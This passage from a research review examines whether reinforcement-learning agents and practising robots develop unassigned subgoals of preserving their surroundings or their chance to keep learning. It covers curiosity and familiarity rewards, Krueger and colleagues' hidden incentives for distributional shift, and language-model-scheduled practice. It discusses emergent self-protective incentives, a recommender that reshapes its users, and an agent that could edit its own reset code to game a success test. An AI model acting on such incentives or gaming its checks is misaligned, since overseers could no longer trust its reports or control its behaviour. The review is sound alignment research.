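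The Pong and juggling agents look similar to the ball-rolling hand that learned not to drop its balls, but they had no 500-point penalty. However, a bounce may be hard to predict, and then the agent earns reward as soon as it hits the ball, whether or not the ball stays in play. Avoiding death is better evidence, because the agent benefits mainly from what it sees later.

Prediction error can stay high even when an agent has nothing left to learn. Burda and colleagues tested such a case by adding a television to a maze of nine rooms, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. Nobody can learn to predict a random channel, so the television keeps supplying reward after the agent has learned everything it can about it. If an agent protected the television, it would preserve that reward but learn nothing more from it. The television drastically slowed the agents' progress towards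 a goal in the maze, though some eventually reached the goal consistently.

### Agents rewarded for familiar scenes

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reversed the reward. Their agents earn more when the current state resembles those they have already met in the same episode:

reward = log p(current state)

The probability p comes from a simple statistical summary of the episode so far, which the policy also receives as input. In a version of Tetris played on a 4-by-10 board, the summary is the fraction of steps on which each square has been filled. If a square has been filled 10% of the time, finding it empty adds log 0.9, or about −0.1, to the reward, and finding it filled adds log 0.1, or about −2.3. Blocks keep arriving whatever the agent does, so it has to clear rows to keep the board looking the same.

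After training, the agent rewarded for familiarity played almost perfectly and stopped losing games, doing as well as one penalized for losing. Agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied piles, and their scores got worse. Berseth and colleagues also measured entropy, roughly how widely each agent's states varied. It was 17.1 for random play, 18.6 for an agent rewarded for novelty and 5.2 for the agent rewarded for familiarity.

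They then put a simulated humanoid in places where it was likely to fall. When it started sliding towards a cliff, it learned to brace itself against the ground at the edge. On a narrow pedestal, it learned to stay on while the simulator pushed it and threw boxes at it. These results are averages over 12 runs. Novelty-seeking agents in the same situations jumped off, which gave them a greater variety of falls.

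The designers rewarded the agents for keeping things the same, but not specifically for clearing rows or bracing against the ground. Preserving order was therefore an assigned objective, and the agents had to learn only how to achieve it. Their behaviour is weaker evidence of an unassigned subgoal than the curious agents' avoidance of death.

The agents also needed help to keep playing. In the shooting game Doom, they learned to die as soon as possible, because a new game returned them to a familiar scene. In Tetris, they could end the game just as deliberately by quickly stacking pieces into a single tower. Berseth and colleagues prevented this in Doom by making the player invulnerable during training. The agent still learned to dodge fireballs. Since it couldn't die, it must have been avoiding the change in what it saw rather than the end of the game.

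In Tetris, a "soft reset" emptied the board when the blocks reached the top, but the episode and the record of earlier boards continued. Losing therefore caused a sudden change in the board instead of ending the episode. The humanoid was also trained in episodes of fixed length, so it couldn't end one by falling. It still learned to fall less on the cliff and the pedestal, but learning on a moving treadmill became difficult.

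In another task, enemies chased the agent through a house, and it could escape into a safe room by finding doors whose locations changed each time. Searching for the doors meant more surprise early in the episode, but reaching the room meant less surprise later. The agent didn't explore enough to find the room with the familiarity reward alone, but it learned to search for the doors when it also received a bonus for visiting new places.

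### Why opposite rewards can both keep an agent in play

Both rewards are available at every step, so an agent can gain by avoiding failure if it expects less reward afterwards. That expectation depends on what the simulator does after a failure.

| What follows a failure | Agents rewarded for novelty | Agents rewarded for familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| The game returns to its usual opening | Avoided dying in Atari games | Died early in Doom, until the designers prevented it |
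| The board empties, but the record of past boards continues | Built varied piles and scored worse in Tetris | Cleared rows and survived |
| The body tumbles in unpredictable ways | Jumped off the cliff and the pedestal | Braced and kept their balance |

In each of these cases, at most one of the two rewards kept the agent in play. A curious agent avoids a restart because it is predictable, while an agent rewarded for familiarity avoids a collapse because it is unpredictable. The power-seeking theorems cover many possible rewards, whereas here a single reward leads the agent to protect itself in one game and to jump off a ledge in another.

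Neither reward clearly leads a robot to protect its cube. A robot rewarded for curiosity gets reward the first few times a cube flies off the table. Once it can predict the falls, it gets little reward from a cube on the floor, so with enough experience of losing cubes it might learn to keep them. But with nobody to return the cube, it would never get that experience. Zhu and colleagues' novelty-rewarded controller had much the same problem with the inescapable sink.

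A robot rewarded for familiarity would be surprised once when the cube fell, but the cube would then lie still, and the scene would be easier to predict than when the robot was handling it. *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (Kaiser and Hamann, 2024) discusses the general form of this objection, the dark-room problem, in which the easiest way to avoid surprise is to find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. Berseth and colleagues chose worlds that keep changing by themselves, which rules out that strategy. They name learning without episodes as a direction for future research, so their results don't cover a robot that practises for days without a reset.

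Like a reset policy, a reward for familiarity could also lead a robot to undo what people do to its table.

### Planning around traps

Neither of these rewards is for a task. In *Reset-Free Lifelong Learning with Skill-Space Planning* (2020), Lu, Abbeel and colleagues instead gave simulated agents ordinary task rewards and asked whether planning would keep them out of "sink states", which yield little reward and are hard to leave. A walking robot that has fallen and can't get up is in a sink state.

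Lu and colleagues first trained a one-legged hopper with frequent resets until it was almost perfect, then let it keep learning without them. It soon failed badly, whether it used soft actor-critic or a similar method that also learned a model of the world. Like the skilled arm that let its peg drift, the hopper failed despite having plenty of reward to lose. Lu and colleagues attribute the failure to the learning itself, because each update to the networks can disturb a working policy, and without resets one bad stretch can end in a fall.

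Their remedy, LiSP, first learns a set of skills, which are short patterns of movement. It rewards skills whose outcomes are predictable and differ from those of other skills. At every step, a planner uses a learned model to simulate sequences of skills up to 180 steps ahead, picks the sequence with the highest predicted task reward and carries out the first movement. In tests on the hopper and a four-legged robot, with a target speed that changed every 1,000 steps, most LiSP runs stayed stable. Soft actor-critic did poorly on both.

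The hopper's balance was partly an assigned objective, though. Its reward at each step was

−5(z − 1.8)² − |v − v*| + |v*|

where z is its height, v its speed and v* the target speed. At a height of 1.3, roughly that of a skilled hopper, the first term subtracts 1.25 points. At a height of 0.3 it subtracts 11.25. Reaching the target speed instead of standing still adds at most 2 points. The hopper therefore had a much stronger reason to stay up than to move, and would have had one even if it had no later hops to protect.

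A simpler task in the same paper avoids this problem. An agent crosses a flat volcano landscape towards a goal, losing points at each step in proportion to its distance from the goal. Some tiles are pits that trap the agent until the pits and goals move, which happens every 100 steps. Standing in lava brings a penalty. Falling into a pit has no penalty of its own, but a trapped agent keeps losing points for being far from the goal.

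All the methods that used a learned model easily avoided the pits. LiSP's skills may explain part of this, because the agent is rewarded when different skills lead to different outcomes, and in a pit they all lead to the same place. But a planner that used individual movements instead of skills also avoided the pits. For that planner, avoiding pits is an instrumental subgoal, since the only reason to stay out of a pit is that falling in would mean missing task reward.

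The agents had considerable help in recognising the danger. They could see where the pits were, and their models had trained on 100,000 demonstrations from a skilled agent with random errors added to its movements. The pits also got in the way of the current goal, as the sink did for MoReFree's agent, so the agents didn't need to consider later practice to avoid them. Lu and colleagues intend their agents to pursue the current task without trying to predict how the world will change.

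It is harder to say whether a longer horizon caused the improvement. The hopper needed a long plan to hop well, but looking further ahead helped little when the planner chose individual movements, because the model's errors accumulated. On a scale where 1 is the best possible performance, planners that chose individual movements scored 0.27 to 0.32 across three hopping tasks when they looked 25 steps ahead, and 0.27 to 0.49 when they looked 180 steps ahead. Planning 180 steps ahead with skills scored 0.81 to 0.88. These scores come from tests after all learning had stopped.

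In another experiment, a planner that planned only five steps ahead mostly kept the hopper from falling while learning continued without resets. It scored the end of each plan with the value function from soft actor-critic, which accounted for later reward. The same value function had failed to protect a hopper without a planner. Planning a few steps with a model therefore prevented many of the falls, probably because the model stayed reliable while the value function was changing.

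### An incentive that selection brings out

The agents described so far looked after their surroundings because their estimates or plans included later reward. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether a learner that ignores the future can come to act as if it cared about it. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data a learner will receive later, caused by its own behaviour. A robot causes such a shift whether it leaves its cube in a corner or puts it back in the middle.

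Their main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. At each step it either cooperates or defects.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent earns half a point more by defecting now, whatever it did last time, but cooperating adds a full point to its next reward. Cooperating is like a robot spending a little effort to leave its cube where the next attempt will be easy. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, while always defecting earns −0.5. By the standard discounted-reward calculation, cooperating is worthwhile if the discount factor is above 0.5.

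Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the learner counted only the immediate reward. Trained in the ordinary way, the agents almost never learned to cooperate. In the paper's terms, the incentive to cooperate was present but hidden, because cooperation would have earned more and the learning method couldn't detect that.

They then added an outer loop called population-based training. Many agents learn side by side, each in its own copy of the game. At regular intervals, a program ranks them by their reward on the most recent step, replaces the worst fifth with copies of agents from the best fifth, and slightly changes the settings that control learning. The reward and discount factor stayed the same, but agents in large populations now often cooperated. Populations ranged from 10 to 1,000 agents, and cooperation was more common in larger populations and with more frequent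 selection.

Selection can favour cooperation even though the program ranks agents on a single step. An agent that habitually cooperates has probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it earns 0 when the program ranks it, while a habitual defector earns −0.5. An agent that switches to defecting earns 0.5 once, and may be copied for it, but then earns less than the cooperators. No agent needs to estimate future reward for this to happen. *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a similar example, in which 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft and a program keeps the one that does best in the last game.

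To check that agents cooperated because their earlier moves benefited them later, Krueger and colleagues moved them to a different copy of the game at every step, so that the benefit went to whichever agent came next instead. This "context swapping" reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was populations of 10 with selection at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Of all these simulations, this one comes closest to a removal test, because it removes the later benefit without changing each agent's immediate choice.

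A short-sighted learner can sometimes cooperate without any selection. With the discount factor at zero, Q-learning settled into mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. Q-learning averages the rewards that have followed each move. While the agent is cooperating, most of its cooperative moves follow other cooperative moves and earn 0. If it switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 at first, but later losses pull down the average for defecting until it is no higher than the average for cooperating. The agent settled into cooperating only when Krueger and colleagues started it with a cooperative previous move and an artificial memory of earning −0.5 for defecting, and it always learned to defect without that start.

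Many laboratories run an informal version of the outer loop when they train several robots and keep the best. The incentive would appear in the same way only if each candidate kept its own table between rounds of selection, with the objects where it had left them, and its score depended on how well it did there. Rotating policies among tables would remove most of the benefit of preserving a table, as context swapping did.

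Selecting robots by how well they perform from a fresh start could instead favour those whose habits gave them useful practice, much as selecting algorithms by the deployment measure would. Those habits would preserve the robot's chance to learn rather than its reward on the next attempt. Krueger and colleagues' game can't show this, because cooperating raises the agent's next reward without teaching it anything.

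The last experiment shows how a system's incentive to change its own data can work against learning. A simulated news service predicts which articles its users will click. Users grow more interested in the topics they are shown, and those who dislike what they are shown tend to leave. Over 20 runs, adding selection made the predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests change more and faster, and made the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left.

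The service did better partly because its users had become easier to predict. A robot with the same incentive might keep its cube within easy reach and never practise the difficult grasps near the edge. Context swapping didn't solve the problem here. Krueger and colleagues think it was unsuitable because the copies of the simulation become increasingly different, and the best prediction in one may be wrong in another.

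### Later work and physical robots

None of these experiments used a physical robot, and no published study appears to have repeated them on one. Researchers have continued to use both kinds of reward, mostly in simulation. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added Berseth and colleagues' reward to a learner that sets energy prices, and found that simulated energy use became more consistent. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) and *Learning to See through Action* (2026) both rewarded simulated robots for curiosity. *Learning to See through Action* resets its scenes to random starting positions, so its robots gain little by preserving them.

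The nearest physical counterpart is Kaiser and Hamann's work on robot swarms. Each robot has one network that chooses its actions and another that predicts what its sensors will detect next. An evolutionary program keeps the pairs of networks that predict most accurately, averaged over all the robots and sensors. This reward for accurate prediction is related to, but differs from, Berseth and colleagues' reward for familiar scenes. Each robot's surroundings include the other robots, whose movements make it harder to avoid surprise by sitting still.

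In simulations with 100 agents on a grid, rewarding accurate predictions produced swarms that assembled themselves into patterns. The patterns were a by-product, because nobody rewarded any particular arrangement. Kaiser and Hamann also evolved behaviours on real robots, including some that involved moving objects.

It is hard to tell whether the robots maintained those patterns to keep their surroundings predictable. A pair of networks can score well either because the robot makes its surroundings match the predictions or because the predictor has adapted to whatever the robot does. Kaiser and Hamann say it is generally difficult to determine which has happened. Disturbing a finished pattern and comparing how robots with and without the prediction reward respond would help to distinguish between these explanations.

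## Robots whose practice is scheduled by language models

A robot that has just put a cube into a bowl can practise taking it out, and if it drops the cube beside the bowl, it can try again. Nobody has to restore the scene in either case, as long as a system can work out from the scene what to practise next. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, gave part of that job to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text as input. They argue that putting scattered objects back can be harder than the original task, so a robot able to restore any scene would already have much of the skill it was supposed to learn.

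The FIND system has no reset policy and no reward for returning anything to its starting place. Earlier robots kept practising largely because their designers had given them that objective, so something else has to keep FIND's robot practising.

### How FIND picks a task

The robot is a single arm at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree. People chose its eight tasks to form four reversible pairs: putting a cube in the bowl and taking it out, stacking the cubes and unstacking them, opening the drawer and closing it, and hanging the mug and taking it down.

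1. The vision-language model looks at a camera image and works out the state of the scene. FIND then rules out the tasks that this state doesn't allow, such as closing a drawer that is already closed. People wrote both the list of tasks and the rules for when each is possible.
2. Each remaining task gets a weight of 1 − p, where p is its success rate over the last 20 attempts. A small minimum weight keeps mastered tasks from disappearing. The program draws one task at random, in proportion to the weights.
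3. The camera takes a picture, the arm makes its attempt and the camera takes another. The model compares the two pictures and records a success or a failure.
4. The result updates p and also serves as the reward for learning, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Suppose two tasks are possible, with recent success rates of 0.9 and 0.4. Their weights are 0.1 and 0.6, so the program picks the first with probability 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14, and the second with probability 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. The rule doesn't take into account the scene each attempt will leave, so the probabilities would be the same even if failures at the harder task often wedged the mug behind the drawer.

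The language model therefore only recognises the scene and judges the result, while a formula determines which task the robot practises. Fang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra, which identified the possible tasks correctly 96% of the time on 100 test scenes and judged all 100 test pairs of pictures correctly.

The reward doesn't distinguish between scenes either. The robot gets the same 0 whether the mug ends up standing beside its tree or on its side in a corner. The arm's movements come from a frozen vision-language-action model, plus small corrections from a second network that learns during practice. FIND applies a correction only when the Q-function predicts that it will improve on the original movement by more than a set margin. This protects the robot's existing skill from bad corrections but doesn't protect the scene.

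### Six hours of practice

FIND raised the average success rate over the eight tasks from 55% to 71.9%. People judged the attempts, 20 per task in each of five training runs. Improvement was markedly slower when Fang and colleagues removed the weighting by recent failure, and removing the check on corrections also worsened the result.

In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, and a person had to restore the scene 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. In 21 of the 30 cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward pose, in 7 it had left objects that were hard to separate, and in 2 an object was out of reach.

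Only two of the 30 objects were out of the arm's reach. The robot could touch most of the others but not pick them up, as with the apple in the experiments on detecting near-irreversible states. Fang and colleagues attribute the interventions mainly to the underlying model not being good at recovering from positions that the training data covered poorly, such as unusual mug poses.

The reversible pairs and the person in the room kept practice going. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work for tasks that don't naturally set up another useful task.

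The weighting may even have increased the need for help, because it favours tasks the robot often fails at, and failures scatter the objects. Fang and colleagues ran FIND without the weighting but published a count of interventions only for a run with it. Comparing interventions per 100 attempts with and without the weighting would show whether the faster learning came with more work for people.

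### Planning a way to practise

FIND can also be slow to pick the step that would let it practise its weakest task. Suppose the mug is on its tree. The robot's weakest task is hanging the mug, with a success rate of 0.4, but it can't practise that until it has taken the mug down, which has a success rate of 0.9. Suppose it could also stack the cubes (0.5), put one in the bowl (0.7) or open the drawer (0.8). Taking the mug down has a weight of 0.1 out of a total of 1.1, so the program picks it only one time in 11. The program will pick it eventually because the draw is random, but the weighting rule ignores the fact that taking the mug down makes the weakest task possible.

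The program in *Practice Makes Perfect* (Kumar, Silver and colleagues, 2024) works in the opposite order, first choosing a skill and then planning how to reach a state where the robot can practise it. It uses no language model. The robot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot with an arm, practises in the free time between goals that people give it. Its skills, such as picking up and sweeping, come ready-made, and it learns only their settings, such as where to put an object down or how fast to sweep.

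To choose a skill to practise, the program estimates how often each one currently succeeds, predicts how much another round of practice would improve it, and calculates how much that would help with the tasks people set. Improving a skill that no task needs would not help. If a task needs three skills that succeed 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, and their successes are independent, the plan succeeds 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36% of the time. Raising the weakest skill to 60% would increase that to 43%, while raising the middle one to 90% would increase it to only about 41%.

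The program then sets the chosen skill's starting conditions as a goal and plans how to reach them. In one environment, the robot has to put two toys in a bin, which is best done by sweeping them off a table with a brush. To practise a single sweep, it may need a chain of up to 19 skills, which can include dragging a chair out of the way and fetching the brush.

This is the closest any of these systems comes to an explicit subgoal of being able to practise. The robot gets no reward for standing at the table with a brush. The program directs the robot to that state only because practising there should improve its performance on later tasks.

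A simulated experiment supports this reading, because changing the assigned task changed which situations the robot arranged for itself. When the goal was to put both toys in the bin, the robot practised sweeping 110 times on average and never practised dropping a toy straight into the bin. When the goal was to put away just one toy, it practised dropping 306 times and never practised sweeping, and its practice at picking up the brush fell from 217 times to 88.

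The designers still supplied the general aim of practising. One line of their algorithm makes the robot plan a way to a state where the chosen skill can begin. The robot works out only which states those are and how to reach them.

Kumar and colleagues didn't test their method with only that line removed. One comparison method did no planning and chose at random among the skills possible in the current state. It solved none of the test tasks, but it also lacked the rule for choosing useful skills. Other methods kept the planning but chose skills differently, and they also did worse than the full method.

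One of these, Fail Focus, always practised the skill with the lowest success rate. This is a stricter version of FIND's preference, and it wasted practice time when a skill was impossible. In one simulation, a ball always rolls off a slanted table unless the robot first puts down a ring to hold it, and Fail Focus kept practising placing the ball directly on the slope. FIND would also give an impossible task the highest possible weight, but it avoids the problem by assuming that its pretrained model has some skill at every task on the list.

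On the real robot, success at the ball task rose from 0% to 80% after 240 uses of its skills, and success at the toy task rose from 53% to 93%. Each task had five runs of one to three hours, with only three test attempts at each stage. No other method ran on the real robot for comparison.

Kumar and colleagues assume that the robot can reach the start of every skill from any state. No mistake can then end its practice, so their method gives the robot no reason to be careful. They also call their approach "perhaps overly myopic", because it doesn't consider how practising one skill might make it quicker to practise another.

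### Reset routines written by coding agents

*ENPIRE* goes back to resetting the scene and uses a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs. In the first stage, the agent writes a reset routine, a check for success and safety limits for the arm, while people assess the results and give feedback. In the second stage, the agent can use these programs but not change them, and it works on the policy by reading research papers, editing the training code and running trials on the robot.

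One task is to seat a graphics card in its slot on a motherboard. The reset routine finds the board and slot in the camera image, grips the card, checks the force on the gripper in case the card has slipped, pulls it out and carries it to a parking position without hitting anything. The agents also built failure checks and retries into their reset routines.

A language model worked out these steps, but people had asked for a reset. In another task, the robot puts pins into 4-millimetre holes, and the written instructions say it must pick up a pin and hold it over the hole at the start of each episode. Restoring the scene was therefore an assigned objective, given in words instead of as a numerical reward.

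The fixed interfaces also stop the agent from editing the reset routine to make the task easier. The second stage requires 50 successes in a row, which the agent might otherwise reach by starting each attempt with the pin already halfway into the hole.

They also prevent ENPIRE from showing whether an agent would protect its ability to keep practising without being asked, because a working reset routine exists before the second stage begins. A more informative experiment would give the agent the same tools and the same target of 50 successes, but no reset routine and no request for one. If the agent wrote one to run more trials, resetting would be an instrumental subgoal. A model that can reason about what an experiment needs seems quite likely to do this. But the subgoal would belong to the agent writing the code, and the policy moving the arm could still do nothing to protect its next attempt.

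The hardware also helps keep practice going. The gripper can apply only a limited force, so when an attempt is badly aligned, the arm stalls instead of breaking something. Eight robots, each with its own agent, reached near-perfect pin insertion in about 40 minutes, while one robot took more than an hour and a half. But the eight robots spent a smaller share of their time practising, because their agents spent longer reading about one another's work.

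### The work that goes into the scene

Much of the human effort behind unattended practice goes into choosing and altering the objects before the robot starts. *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues, 2024) describes how much of this effort its experiments needed. The robots imitated human demonstrations, then attempted the tasks by themselves and learned from their successes.

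They first considered having the robot fold laundry, but reduced the task to folding one sock because a pile of laundry has too many possible starting arrangements. The robot could reset the sock by flinging it, but the program couldn't reliably tell whether the sock was folded. A classifier trained on hundreds of labelled attempts was still wrong about 15% of the time. Using a shorter, stiffer sock and a table surface with more friction didn't solve the problem.

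So they switched to hanging an oven mitt on a hook, where success is easy to detect. About once in 100 attempts, the mitt got stuck under the hook or fell out of the workspace, so they tied a string to it that the robot could use to pull it back. Then the success rate of an unchanging policy fell over several hundred attempts in a day, and recovered after the mitt had rested for several hours. They suspect that handling had gradually bent the mitt out of shape. For the main experiments on real robots, they settled on hanging a roll of tape on a hook and putting a plastic nut on a peg.

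The final set-up was reliable because people had discarded the laundry, the sock and the mitt. Mirchandani and colleagues say that a reset that fails even 1% of the time requires significant human monitoring. In FIND's six-hour run, a person had to step in on 6.6% of attempts.

Kumar and colleagues made similar preparations for their robot. They 3D-printed blockers to stop the ring sliding off the table, added a printed part to the brush to stop it slipping in the gripper, and put wheels on furniture that the robot couldn't otherwise drag. They also chose toys heavy enough that they wouldn't always bounce out of the bin. When the robot lost sight of an object, a separate program had it look around from a series of positions. If it still hadn't found the object after more than ten looks, a person took control and pointed the robot at it. The assumption that the robot can never get stuck held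 partly because of these preparations and interventions.

Mirchandani and colleagues also asked whether unattended practice was worth the effort. With 20 human demonstrations, the robot hung the tape 44% of the time. Adding 40 of its own successful attempts raised this to 55%, but adding 320 left it below 50%. Adding 30 more human demonstrations instead raised it to 80%. They conclude that collecting a few more demonstrations is usually a better use of people's time.

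The results on the nut task are less clear. Adding 50 demonstrations raised success from 44% to 53%, while adding 100 of the robot's own successes raised it to 58%. With 100 test attempts each, the difference between 53% and 58% could be chance. Their experiments also mostly covered robots that imitated successes at a single task. FIND's robot learned from its failures as well as its successes across eight tasks and gained 17 percentage points, although it started with 50 demonstrations of each task.

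### What a scheduler would do if it valued later practice

FIND's weights could be a starting point for a scheduler that looks further ahead. Suppose an attempt at a task with success rate p is worth 1 − p points, as a rough measure of how much the robot still has to learn from it. The mug is on its tree, and the only other object is the drawer, which the robot opens and closes with a success rate of 0.8. Two attempts at the drawer are worth 0.4 points. Taking the mug down is worth 0.1, but nine times out of ten it makes hanging the mug possible, which is worth 0.6. If the robot fails to take the mug down, it can still use the drawer. The total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.66 points. A scheduler that looked two attempts ahead would therefore have the robot take the mug down, because it could then probably practise hanging it.

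Such a scheduler would also account for the practice time a task might lose. In the earlier example, the two tasks have success rates of 0.9 and 0.4 and are worth 0.1 and 0.6 points per attempt. Suppose one attempt in five at the harder task leaves an object where only a person can free it, and the easier task never does. If help takes as long as k attempts to arrive, the harder task yields 0.6 points in the time of 1 + k/5 attempts, on average. It yields points faster than the easier task as long as k is below 25, which is about 20 minutes at FIND's pace of about 47 seconds per attempt.

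The scheduler should therefore choose the harder task when a person is in the room. If nobody will come until morning, it should choose the easier task for most of the night and switch to the harder one near the end, when getting stuck would lose little practice. If the success rates stay fixed, the best time to switch is nine attempts, or about seven minutes, before the end. FIND's rule would choose the harder task 86% of the time throughout, and on an unattended night the robot would typically be stuck after about six attempts.

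Saving risky practice for last would be good evidence that a scheduler gave weight to later practice. A merely cautious scheduler would avoid risks to the end, and one that maximized learning from only the next attempt would take them from the beginning. The example also shows a drawback of protecting later practice, since the robot would spend most of an unattended night on what it already did well.

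*Deliberate Practice* (2026) describes a robot that chooses what to practise based partly on how many attempts it has left. With a small budget, it practises making toast, which is easy and earns 1 point. With a budget of 60 attempts, it practises microwaving oatmeal instead, because it has time to learn something harder. The budget is fixed, and the robot's task is to use it well. According to Telrandhe and Sharma, the method counts every attempt equally, whether it takes 18 seconds or 48, and whether or not a person has to help at the end.

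Their own proposal puts a price on those differences. It scores a period of practice as

total over all attempts of (improvement in skill − cost of the attempt)

where the cost combines robot time, joint movement as a stand-in for wear, and calls to a person. The scheduler could attempt a task, ask for help or reposition the cube so that the next attempt starts from a better place. Repositioning would be maintenance behaviour, chosen because it was worth its price.

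Whether their scheduler would choose repositioning depends on how it assigns credit. They describe scoring each attempt by the success it produced minus its cost. Repositioning completes neither of the robot's two tasks, so it would have a cost and no success to offset it unless the scheduler also credited it with improving the next attempt's chances. The formula's total would include that benefit, but a rule that scored each action separately could miss it.

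They haven't run this scheduler on the arm yet, but they did replay a simpler rule on their recorded attempts. The rule was to request help only if a fresh start would improve the next attempt's chances by enough to justify a person's time, and it never led to a request. Attempts at placing made straight after a failed one had succeeded 8 times out of 13, about the same as the overall rate of 28 out of 47. A better start made no measurable difference, so this robot can't be used to show that a scheduler takes good starting positions into account.

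*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes EmbodiedRSI, which picks experiments that should distinguish between its competing hypotheses and learns which memories to keep based on how much they help it improve later. This protects information, which a robot can lose just as it can lose an object. The survey also covers AutoRT, in which language models proposed tasks for 53 robots over seven months and checked the tasks against a written list of rules. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) proposes a practice agent that would favour tasks with a high reward and a large gap between the robot's current success and what it could reach.

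Han and colleagues state that autonomous improvement depends on keeping the robot where it can still have informative interactions. Their recent examples are RoboClaw, which pairs forward operation with recovery, and RADAR, which coordinates data collection and resets. In these descriptions, the designers built recovery into the system.

Fang and colleagues want future versions of FIND to reason over longer sequences of skills, discover ways to recover or rearrange objects, and build their own routes between useful scenes. If a language model did this reasoning, it would be harder to tell where any caution came from. A model trained on a lot of text about kitchens may keep a mug away from the edge of a table because people generally do, without accounting for the practice the robot would lose if the mug fell.

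Experimenters could separate these explanations by letting the model choose the task and telling it how long the session will last. If it avoids risky attempts when told that six more hours of practice remain, but not when told that the next attempt is the last, it is probably protecting its ability to keep practising. If it is equally careful either way, it more likely learned the habit from its training data. The instructions would have to leave out any request to keep the workspace usable, since that would make doing so an assigned objective again.
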